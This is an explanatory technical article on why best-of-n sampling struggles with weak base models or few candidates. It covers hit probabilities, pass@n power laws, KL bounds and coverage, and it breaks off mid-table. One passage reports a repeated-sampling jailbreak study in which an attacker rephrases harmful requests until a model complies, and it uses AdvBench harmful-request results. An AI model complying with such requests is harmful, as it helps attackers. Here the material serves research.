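# Why best-of-n sampling fails with a weak base model or few candidates, and what has been proposed instead

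## Best-of-n sampling and the distribution it draws from

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several complete responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The method is a form of inference-time alignment, which covers techniques that improve a model's responses while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. It also meets the narrower definition in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which limits the term to methods that need no access to the parameters and so would exclude any that take gradients through the model.

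The standard alternative to best-of-n is to train the language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights until its responses score well. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as unstable and expensive, and notes that developers must repeat it whenever they modify the reward model. With best-of-n, they only need to load the new reward model. However, best-of-n requires more computation at inference, since the language model writes n responses for every one it returns.

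### The procedure

The *base policy*, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the probability distribution that the frozen language model defines over responses, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The model can be a raw pretrained model or one that has already gone through RLHF. The *true reward* is the quality one wants from a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests. Best-of-n sampling has no access to the true reward, so it relies on a *reward model* $r$. This is usually a learned model that takes the prompt and the response and outputs a numerical estimate of the true reward, which can be wrong.

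Best-of-n then takes three steps:

1. Draw n responses independently from the base policy. These form the candidate set.
2. Score each candidate with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Here is an invented example with n = 4 and the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" (the answer is 408).

| Response | Reward-model score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "398" | −1.2 | no |
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 1.9 | yes |
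| "About 400" | 0.3 | no |
| "340 + 68, so 418" | 1.4 | no |

Best-of-4 returns the second response. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change the result. If the model had not written the second response, the procedure would have returned 418, since it has no step that could have corrected the addition.

The method goes back to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues were training models to summarise Reddit posts and wanted a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post to test how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores stopped reflecting quality. At equal average reward, human labellers judged the best-of-n and reinforcement-learning summaries to be of similar quality, though the policy trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from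 the model it started from.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-based web browser. Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64 to the same model without it 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model instead, the figure was 58%. One explanation Nakano and colleagues offer is that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and choose with hindsight.

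### The reward-tilted distribution

Best-of-n looks like a rule of thumb, and it helps to have an ideal to compare it with. The usual ideal is the policy $\pi$ that earns a high score while staying close to the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term contains the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

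$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the base policy. It is measured in nats because the logarithms here are natural. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. A small divergence is desirable because it suggests that the model has kept most of its existing abilities.

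This objective has an exact solution, the *reward-tilted distribution*:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The distribution multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. It stays close to the base policy when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when $\beta$ is small. Sampling from it directly is impractical, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every response the model could write. RLHF approximates the distribution through training, and best-of-n approximates it more crudely.

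Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out exactly which distribution best-of-n samples from. Assume that no two responses tie. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. Best-of-n returns $y$ in the first case but not the second, so

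$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n .$$

A toy model from *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) shows how best-of-n sampling differs from tilting. The model has three possible responses, whose probabilities and rewards are in the first columns below. The remaining columns follow by arithmetic. To make the comparison fair, $\beta$ is set to about 0.34, which gives the tilted distribution the same KL divergence from the base policy as best-of-4 (0.42 nats).

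| Response | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Reward-tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.750 | 0.316 | 0.466 |
| B | 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.820 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.340 |
| *Average reward* | | *0.086* | *0.239* | *0.318* |

Best-of-4 gives half its probability to B, which is barely better than A, because B ranks higher and best-of-4 uses only rank. Tilting depends on the size of the reward, so it puts the probability on C.

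When each response is improbable, the formula for best-of-n simplifies to roughly $n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Best-of-n is therefore also a tilt, with $(n-1)\log F(y)$ in place of the ideal's $r/\beta$. The two agree if $\log F$ increases linearly with the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a continuous one-step output they can agree exactly only in this case, which requires rewards to have a maximum and a density that falls off exponentially below it. There is no reason to expect real reward models to produce this distribution.

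Approximate agreement is easier to achieve, at least in theory. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) showed that best-of-n and the tilted distribution earn asymptotically equal rewards as responses grow longer. Their result assumes that the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the others and that the reward adds up token by token. Real language models don't pick tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax that assumption to a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the current state, with a reward that adds up over adjacent states. They find that the per-token divergence between the two distributions still goes to zero.

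Both results let the number of draws grow exponentially with the length of the response, as $n=e^{m\delta}$ for $m$ tokens and a budget of $\delta$ nats per token. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens requires $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 draws, whereas Beirami and colleagues consider n below 1,000 to be the range of practical interest. The theorems explain why best-of-n is a sensible method, but they don't guarantee that 8 or 64 draws will land near the optimum.

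Choosing less greedily can also bring the output closer to the tilted distribution. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun and colleagues (2025) pick candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$ instead of always taking the top one, and the output converges to the tilted distribution as n grows. Liu and colleagues add exponentially distributed noise to the scaled scores before taking the maximum, which gives much faster convergence. At n = 10 on the three-response example, with $\beta$ = 0.5, the remaining divergence from the target is 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.006 for the soft version. Both variants still return one of the n candidates, so they change how a candidate is chosen but not how the candidates are generated.

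### How far best-of-n moves from the base policy

For years researchers quoted a simple formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy:

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n, used for the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base model, gives about 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 3.17 at n = 64. Stiennon and colleagues stated it as an equality, and many later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound on the divergence.

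The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. To show this, all possible responses can be arranged by increasing score along the interval from 0 to 1, each occupying a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the base policy is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the response at the rightmost one. The position $u$ of that point has density $nu^{n-1}$, whose KL divergence from the uniform density is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The output depends only on which segment contains the point, and discarding its position within the segment cannot increase the divergence, so this value is an upper bound for the responses.

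How far the true divergence falls below the formula depends on how often draws repeat. If no response has probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 64 and a long answer whose most likely wording has a one-in-a-million chance, that is under 0.01 nats. For short answers, the formula can be far too high. In their most extreme example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the three-response example above, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, while the true value is 0.42.

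Best-of-n is a conservative method. Going from 8 draws to 64 takes eight times the sampling compute but raises the upper bound on the divergence from the base policy by only about two nats. The exact distribution also implies that no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. This cap limits the damage to a good base policy, but it is a problem when good responses are rare, because responses that start at one in a million can reach at most n in a million.

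Results on *win rate* can hide this problem. The win rate is the chance that the best-of-n response outscores one fresh draw from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most $n/(n+1)$. Without ties it equals that value, or 98.5% at n = 64, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) finds that best-of-n has essentially the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as the best possible policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that only sample and score, and suggests that this helps explain its popularity.

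But $n/(n+1)$ does not depend on the quality of the base policy. If a model gets a problem wrong every time, the highest-scoring of its wrong answers at n = 64 will still beat a single attempt 98.5% of the time.

### The claim about weak base policies

Best-of-n is the coarsest of a family of methods that Yuan and colleagues call search within a discrete space (*discrete search* here). These methods use the base policy to propose text and a reward signal to choose among the proposals. Best-of-n chooses once, between complete responses. Chunk-level methods stop after each stretch of text, score several continuations and carry on from the most promising one. Token-level methods compare the candidates for every next token, combining the model's probability with a reward score.

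Yuan and colleagues argue that all such methods struggle to find informative candidates "when the base policy is weak or the candidate set is small". Their framing deserves some care because they are proposing a rival method, Simple Energy Adaptation, which follows gradients to push a response towards higher reward. But Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion from theory, in terms of *coverage*, the probability that the base policy gives to the responses a better policy would produce.

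A base model is "weak" here if it has a low probability of producing a good response to the prompt at hand, regardless of its size or age. Yuan and colleagues examine this probability request by request. A small model is a strong base policy for "What is the capital of France?", while a far larger one is a weak base policy for a competition problem that it solves once in ten thousand tries. Even with the same n and the same reward model, one model can produce plenty of good candidates for one prompt and none for the next.

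## How likely a few draws are to include a good response

For any one prompt, whether best-of-n succeeds depends first on the chance, $\sigma$, that a single draw from the base policy is good. "Good" can mean meeting any pass-or-fail standard, such as giving a correct final answer, writing code that passes its tests, or refusing a harmful request.

### The hit probability

One draw misses with probability $1-\sigma$. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability $(1-\sigma)^n$. The chance that the candidate set contains at least one good response, the *hit probability*, is therefore

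$$P_{\text{hit}} = 1-(1-\sigma)^n .$$

This is a ceiling on the success of best-of-n, which also needs the reward model to rank a good candidate first. Solving for n gives the number of draws that reaches a target probability $q$:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-\sigma)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\log\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

For a target of 95% the last logarithm is about 3, so the requirement is roughly $3/\sigma$ draws.

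| Chance that one draw is good ($\sigma$) | Hit probability, n = 8 | Hit probability, n = 64 | Draws for 50% | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | over 99.9% | 4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

In the top row, 8 draws usually include a good response, so most of a set of 64 would be unnecessary. In the bottom row, 64 draws are about eight times as likely as 8 to include one, but they still fail more than 99% of the time. The choice between 8 and 64 makes much practical difference only in the middle row.

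When $n\sigma$ is well below 1, the hit probability is close to $n\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ with a weaker base policy therefore has about the same effect as halving the number of candidates $n$, since either change roughly halves the hit probability.

The useful $\sigma$ is the total probability of all good responses. For "What is 17 × 24?", that includes "408", "17 × 24 = 408" and every other response that arrives at the right number. Yuan and colleagues use the same formula but define $\sigma$ as the probability of the optimal response. For a long answer, that probability is tiny even when the model is right half the time, because it covers only one exact wording.

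### How fast the required number of draws grows

The number of draws needed grows as $1/\sigma$, so a response that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws. Yuan and colleagues write that a weaker base model needs "an exponentially larger N", which is wrong if taken literally.

The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the log-probability deficit $d=\log(1/\sigma)$, which is how far the log-probability of a good response lies below zero. A 95% chance of including a good response takes about $3e^{d}$ draws, so each extra nat of deficit multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Yuan and colleagues work with log-probabilities, which makes their wording understandable.

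The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in a response. Suppose all m steps must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p once the earlier ones have. Then $\sigma=p^m$, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about $3p^{-m}$ draws. At p = 0.9, a 10-step solution needs 7 draws, a 50-step solution needs 580, and a 100-step solution needs about 113,000.

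In this regime, a small improvement in the base policy greatly reduces the number of draws needed. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the 100-step solution needs 505 draws instead of 113,000. This calculation is idealised, since a real model can correct its mistakes and its steps are not equally hard. Checking each step as the model writes it would avoid much of the compounding of errors, which is why some methods select between partial responses.

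Even a two-step task can have a near-zero chance of success per attempt if either step is unlikely to succeed. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a paper on generating scientific hypotheses, treats each attempt as finding the right inspiration and then composing a hypothesis from it. In its experiments, brute-force sampling produced valid hypotheses for the more accessible research papers and then levelled off, with many papers still without a valid hypothesis at any practical sampling budget.

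### Why an average over prompts hides the problem

The hit probability describes a single prompt, but published results are nearly always averages over a benchmark. The standard measure is *pass@n*, the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. It is the hit probability averaged over problems. Many papers call it "coverage", but Huang and colleagues use that word for a different quantity.

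$\sigma$ varies between prompts, and averaging the hit probabilities across prompts is not the same as calculating the hit probability from the average $\sigma$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a two-problem dataset to illustrate how single-problem curves combine. The two datasets below also have two problems each. In the first, both problems have $\sigma$ = 0.1. In the second, one has 0.199 and the other 0.001, which gives the same average.

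| | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems at 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| One at 0.199, one at 0.001 | 10% | 42% | 53% |

These datasets look the same when the model gets a single attempt per problem. With 64 draws, the first is solved, but the success rate on the second is only just above half because almost all the draws on the harder problem fail.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that in general, pass@n is at most $1-(1-s)^n$, where $s$ is the average success rate. The two are equal only if every problem has the same rate. This is because $(1-\sigma)^n$ is a convex function of a problem's success rate $\sigma$. Lowering one problem's rate and raising another's by the same amount adds more misses on the first than it removes on the second. The gap between pass@n and the bound grows as the rates vary more widely.

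### What the measured curves look like

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old on mathematics and coding tasks, with up to 10,000 independent samples per problem. Pass@n rose steadily as n increased from 1 to 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, which beat the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%.

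Those gains are much smaller than the average success rates would suggest, and newer measurements show the same gap. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@n on hard geometry problems rises from 36% at one draw to 68% at 8 and 79% at 16. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The last column of the table below gives the probability that at least one draw would be correct if every problem had the average success rate.

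| Model and task | Source | One draw | n | Measured pass@n | With equal $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, hard geometry | *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | 36% | 8 | 68% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Bay and Yearick | 27% | 256 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | Brown and colleagues | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
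| Pythia-160M, MATH | Brown and colleagues | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | Brown and colleagues | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |

Brown and colleagues correctly describe the Gemma result as an improvement of more than 300 times, but the model still left 93% of the problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts at each. Eight Pythia models solved none of the same programming problems in as many attempts. Brown and colleagues speculate that this is because the Pythia models' training data contained less code.

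Brown and colleagues found that the curves often followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of pass@n falls roughly as $n^{-b}$ for some constant b. On a single problem, however, the failure rate $(1-\sigma)^n$ falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential fall and showed that the power law appears only after averaging over problems. It comes from a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates.

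The mechanism is easy to see. After n draws, the problems without a single success are mostly those with $\sigma$ below about $1/n$. The failure rate of the whole benchmark is therefore roughly the share of problems below that threshold, and more draws help only as fast as the falling threshold leaves problems behind. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

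$$\int_0^1 (1-\sigma)^n\,d\sigma=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

At n = 64 that is 1.5%, even though a problem with the average $\sigma$ of one half would almost never produce 64 misses in a row. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b arises exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like $\sigma^{b-1}$. The smaller b is, the more problems have success rates near zero.

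Failures fall slowly when the exponent b is small. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the remaining failures takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many draws. With b = 0.3, each halving multiplies the number of draws by about ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed a jailbreaking experiment, in which an attacker repeats a harmful request in varied forms until the model complies. For most models, the attacker's failures fell as a power law. They fell faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model on which the attack eventually worked for every request. This exception supports the explanation, because that model had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

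The hardest problems determine the curve at large n, so a small experiment is little help in predicting it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that extending a straight line on logarithmic axes can predict success rates above 100%. They predict more accurately by fitting a distribution of success rates and using most of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, since learning whether an easy problem has a rate of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects the forecast. Their test data are limited to 10,000 samples per problem, so they cannot measure rates below about one in 10,000.

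With the few samples drawn in ordinary use, the uncertainty is far greater. Eight misses in a row are consistent, at the 95% level, with any $\sigma$ up to 31%, so they don't establish that a prompt is out of reach. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) reports results for four open models on three reasoning benchmarks. Among the problems that six random samples all missed, six deterministic attempts using the same amount of compute solved between 10% and 29%. This shows that some problems with no success in six draws are hard for the model, while others were missed by chance. It doesn't show that deterministic decoding is better, since six fresh random samples would also have solved some of those problems.

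One response to this variation is to set n separately for each prompt. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, choose between 1 and 8 draws based on features such as a prompt's length and the density of its mathematical symbols. On two mathematics benchmarks, their method used 1.4% to 14.5% fewer samples than taking 8 draws for every prompt. The largest saving came with a loss of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy. The method takes fewer draws on easy prompts, but because it is capped at 8, it doesn't help with a prompt whose $\sigma$ is one in a thousand.

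### The minimum number of draws on AdvBench

Yuan and colleagues looked for the same effect in safety. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted a response as good if a separate classifier judged it safe. For each request, they found the minimum N at which best-of-n sampling produced a good response. They then grouped the requests and compared the log-probabilities that the base model gave to good responses. The minimum N rose as the log-probability fell.

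This matches the hit formula. The first good response takes $1/\sigma$ draws on average, so requests with rarer good responses should have higher minimums. The result helps confirm that the problem occurs in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the exact rate of growth, for two reasons.

The number of draws a single run needs to find a good response is a noisy measure of $\sigma$. At $\sigma$ = 0.01, a run needs 100 draws on average, but about one run in twenty finds a good response within 5 draws, and another one in twenty needs 299 or more. The log-probability of a particular safe response is also a poor estimate of $\sigma$, because a model can refuse a request in many ways.

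Yuan and colleagues conclude that, for a given request, a weaker base model needs a larger N. Their grouping compares different requests, which is slightly different, but the formula supports both conclusions.

Their main safety results are consistent with a tail of difficult requests. With a 1-billion-parameter base model, 66% of single responses were harmful. Best-of-8 reduced this to 49% and best-of-32 to 44%, but best-of-64 did not reduce it further. If every request had the same 34% chance of a safe response, only 3.6% of requests would lack a safe candidate at n = 8. So either the chance varies greatly between requests, or the reward model often passed over safe candidates. The harmful rate of the returned responses is not enough to tell which.

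### When quality is a matter of degree

In many tasks, such as summarization, response quality is a matter of degree. Best-of-n should return the best of the n draws, so the relevant quantity is their expected maximum score.

Suppose that the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected best score is $\mu+s\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

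$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz .$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a draw below $z$. The factor $n\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the density of the maximum, since any of the n draws can be the one at $z$ while the other n − 1 lie below it.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
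| $m_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

The first few draws help the most. Eight draws raise the expected best score by 1.42 standard deviations over a single draw. Increasing the number eightfold, to 64, adds only another 0.92, and each further doubling adds less than the one before. For large $n$, the maximum grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

If scores are normally distributed and a response counts as good when it scores at least two standard deviations above the mean, the hit probability $\sigma$ is 0.023 and the first good response takes 44 draws on average. With a threshold of three standard deviations it takes about 740 draws, and with four it takes about 32,000.

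The average rewards that Yuan and colleagues report on AdvBench allow a rough test of the normal model. For their 3-billion-parameter base model, a single response scored −11.95 on average, and best-of-8, best-of-32 and best-of-64 improved on that by 3.47, 5.09 and 5.82 points. Dividing each gain by the corresponding $m_n$ gives 2.44, 2.46 and 2.48, so the gains are almost exactly what normal scores with a standard deviation of about 2.5 would produce. The fit is worse for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the same division gives 1.25, 1.50 and 1.63. Its scores seem to have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

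On the same test, single responses from the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had gone through safety training, averaged −2.36. To match that, best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter base model would have to gain 9.6 points, or nearly four standard deviations. That would take more than 10,000 draws if the normal model held that far out, which is doubtful. A base model that starts this far behind cannot close the gap with 64 draws. These are reward-model scores, not measures of true quality, so they only indicate the rough size of the gap.

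### Candidates that differ too little

The expected best score depends on the spread $s$ as well as the mean. If all the candidates have the same quality, choosing among them with a reward model cannot improve the result, however many there are. A candidate is *informative* if its true quality differs from that of the other candidates. Eight differently worded solutions that all contain the same error are not informative. Eight equally good solutions are not informative either, but this does no harm because any of them is a good choice.

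Best-of-n can gain only from differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose that 80% of the variance in scores across a benchmark comes from some prompts being easier than others, and 20% from differences between responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation among responses to the same prompt is then $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, times the total standard deviation. Best-of-64 gains 1.05 total standard deviations, about the same as best-of-4 would gain if all the variance came from differences between responses to the same prompt.

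Bay and Yearick measured how concentrated a model's answers can be. They analysed the 256 answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave to each mathematics problem, and computed the effective number of answers,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_a p_a^2},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number is 2.6. Across the 500 problems, the median for 256 samples was about 13.

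Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions and found that repeated draws on one problem were practically independent, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007. The hit formula therefore still holds for each problem, and all 256 draws count toward the chance of a hit, even though their effective number is only 13. A correct answer that turns up twice in 256 samples barely changes the effective number, yet it counts fully as a hit. When most of the probability sits on a few wrong answers, little remains for the right one, so concentration lowers the chance of a hit by reducing $\sigma$.

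The concentration can also affect whole responses. In one AdvBench example, Yuan and colleagues found that the highest-scoring responses among 64 samples tended to be very similar to one another and still had relatively low rewards.

Some of this sameness comes from training. Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions usually makes its first attempt better, but it can also lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore argues for reporting the whole curve of success rate against number of samples, up to 256. In an invented example, a model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.05. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 12.5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%, which makes the trained model a much worse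 base policy for best-of-64.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace part of the loss to "forks in the road", points in a solution where several continuations look equally reasonable and the preceding text doesn't show which will work. Training examples usually contain only the branch that succeeded, so the model learns to commit to a branch without learning how to choose one.

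They tested this on two small models with a path-finding puzzle whose first step is a blind choice between two branches. When the training solutions ran from start to target, pass@1 improved steadily during training, but success over many attempts rose and then fell. When the same solutions ran backwards from the target, which removes the blind choice, success stayed near perfect at every number of attempts. By the end of the forward training, the model assigned high probability to the branch it chose, whether that branch was right or wrong.

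A second experiment used grade-school mathematics, with half the training solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. Success over many attempts eventually dropped sharply when each problem appeared in only one style, but only slightly when every problem appeared in both. The overall mix was the same in both cases, so the size of the drop depended on whether the model saw alternative solutions to the same problem.

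### What more variety gains and costs

The simplest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the *temperature* T. The sampler divides the logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, by T before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Values above 1 make rare tokens more likely, which can introduce unusual ideas that a problem needs but also errors that spoil a sound solution.

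A toy calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose a good response must take an unusual first step, to which the model gives probability 0.01. It must then get a number of routine tokens right, each with probability 0.99 against a single wrong alternative. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of the unusual step from 0.01 to 0.045 but lowers the probability of getting each routine token right from 0.99 to 0.955.

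| Routine tokens after the unusual step | $\sigma$ at T = 1 | $\sigma$ at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.61% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 0.13% | 0.0005% |

With 20 routine tokens, the higher temperature more than doubles $\sigma$, but with 200 it leaves almost no chance of success. Whether a higher temperature helps depends on how many places in the response need variety and how many need precision, because the same temperature applies to both.

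Other methods add variety only where it is likely to help. Nguyen and colleagues encourage diversity among the dominant first tokens of a response, where the blind choices often occur, and report that this recovers part of the lost success without retraining. They argue that the model could still produce the lost solutions but had become less likely to do so.

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) pushes samples away from each other during generation. Diffusion language models refine many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. On grade-school mathematics with 10 samples per problem, the baseline never solved 61 problems, and the repulsive method solved 54% of those. In a second generation setting, the baseline never solved 204 problems, and the repulsive method solved 63% of those. Part of this gain is a selection effect, because new baseline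 samples would also solve some of the problems that the first set missed. In the first setting, problems that the baseline already solved more than 35% of the time gained nothing, as expected from the hit formula. The extra variety can also hurt if the system chooses its answer by majority vote, because the right answer can lose its majority even on a problem where all samples previously agreed on it.

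Varying the prompt is another option, and here the arithmetic is more favourable. Suppose that one phrasing of a question gives $\sigma$ = 0.2 and another gives 0.001, and nobody knows in advance which is which. Picking one phrasing at random and drawing 8 responses gives an average hit probability of 42%. Drawing 4 responses from each gives

$$1-0.8^4\times 0.999^4\approx 59\%.$$

Splitting the draws between phrasings protects against relying entirely on a bad one. However, half of the draws then go to the worse phrasing, and 8 draws from the better phrasing alone would have had an 83% chance of including a good response. If every phrasing leads the model to the same mistake, splitting the draws doesn't help.

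Changing the temperature or the prompt changes the base policy. The limits on how far best-of-n can move then apply relative to the new policy, which may already be some distance from the original. They therefore give less protection to a developer who wants to stay close to a well-tested model.

For graded quality, the expected best score is $\mu+s\,m_n$, so a larger spread $s$ can make up for a lower average $\mu$. At n = 8, raising $s$ by 0.1 improves the expected best score if it lowers $\mu$ by less than 0.14. The limit is 0.23 at n = 64 and zero for a single draw. The best temperature for one answer is therefore usually too low for a large candidate set, and a temperature tuned for 64 draws can make results worse when a user can draw only 4.

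## What no method that only samples and scores can overcome

A more sophisticated rule than picking the top-scoring response might get better results from the same samples. Huang and colleagues worked out the most any such rule could gain, which depends on how often the base policy produces good responses and how accurate the reward model is.

In their *sample-and-evaluate framework*, an algorithm can draw complete responses from the base policy and obtain each one's probability under that policy and its reward-model score. The framework counts only the number of draws, n, and ignores all other computation. The algorithm cannot inspect the internals of either model, continue a partial response, or get a score for text that the base policy did not produce. Best-of-n fits this framework, as do the softer selection rules that approximate the reward-tilted distribution.

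Huang and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the average true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the algorithm's output. The comparison policy can be any distribution over responses, such as one that always answers correctly. In the numbers below, rewards run from 0 to 1.

They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on the base policy's own responses, where $r$ is the reward model and $r^\star$ the true reward:

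$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r^\star(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Since this average is over base-policy draws, even a large mistake about a rare response hardly affects it.

### The coverage coefficient

The *coverage coefficient* measures how far the base policy is from producing what a comparison policy $\pi_c$ produces:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

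This is the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. It equals 1 when the policies are identical and grows when the comparison policy favours responses that the base policy rarely draws.

Suppose that a model has only two possible responses, a good one with probability 0.01 and a bad one with probability 0.99. For a comparison policy that gives the good response half the time,

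$$C=0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 25.3 .$$

Here are the results for other comparison policies, along with the largest ratio for any single response.

| Comparison policy's chance of the good response | C | Largest single ratio |
|---|---|---|
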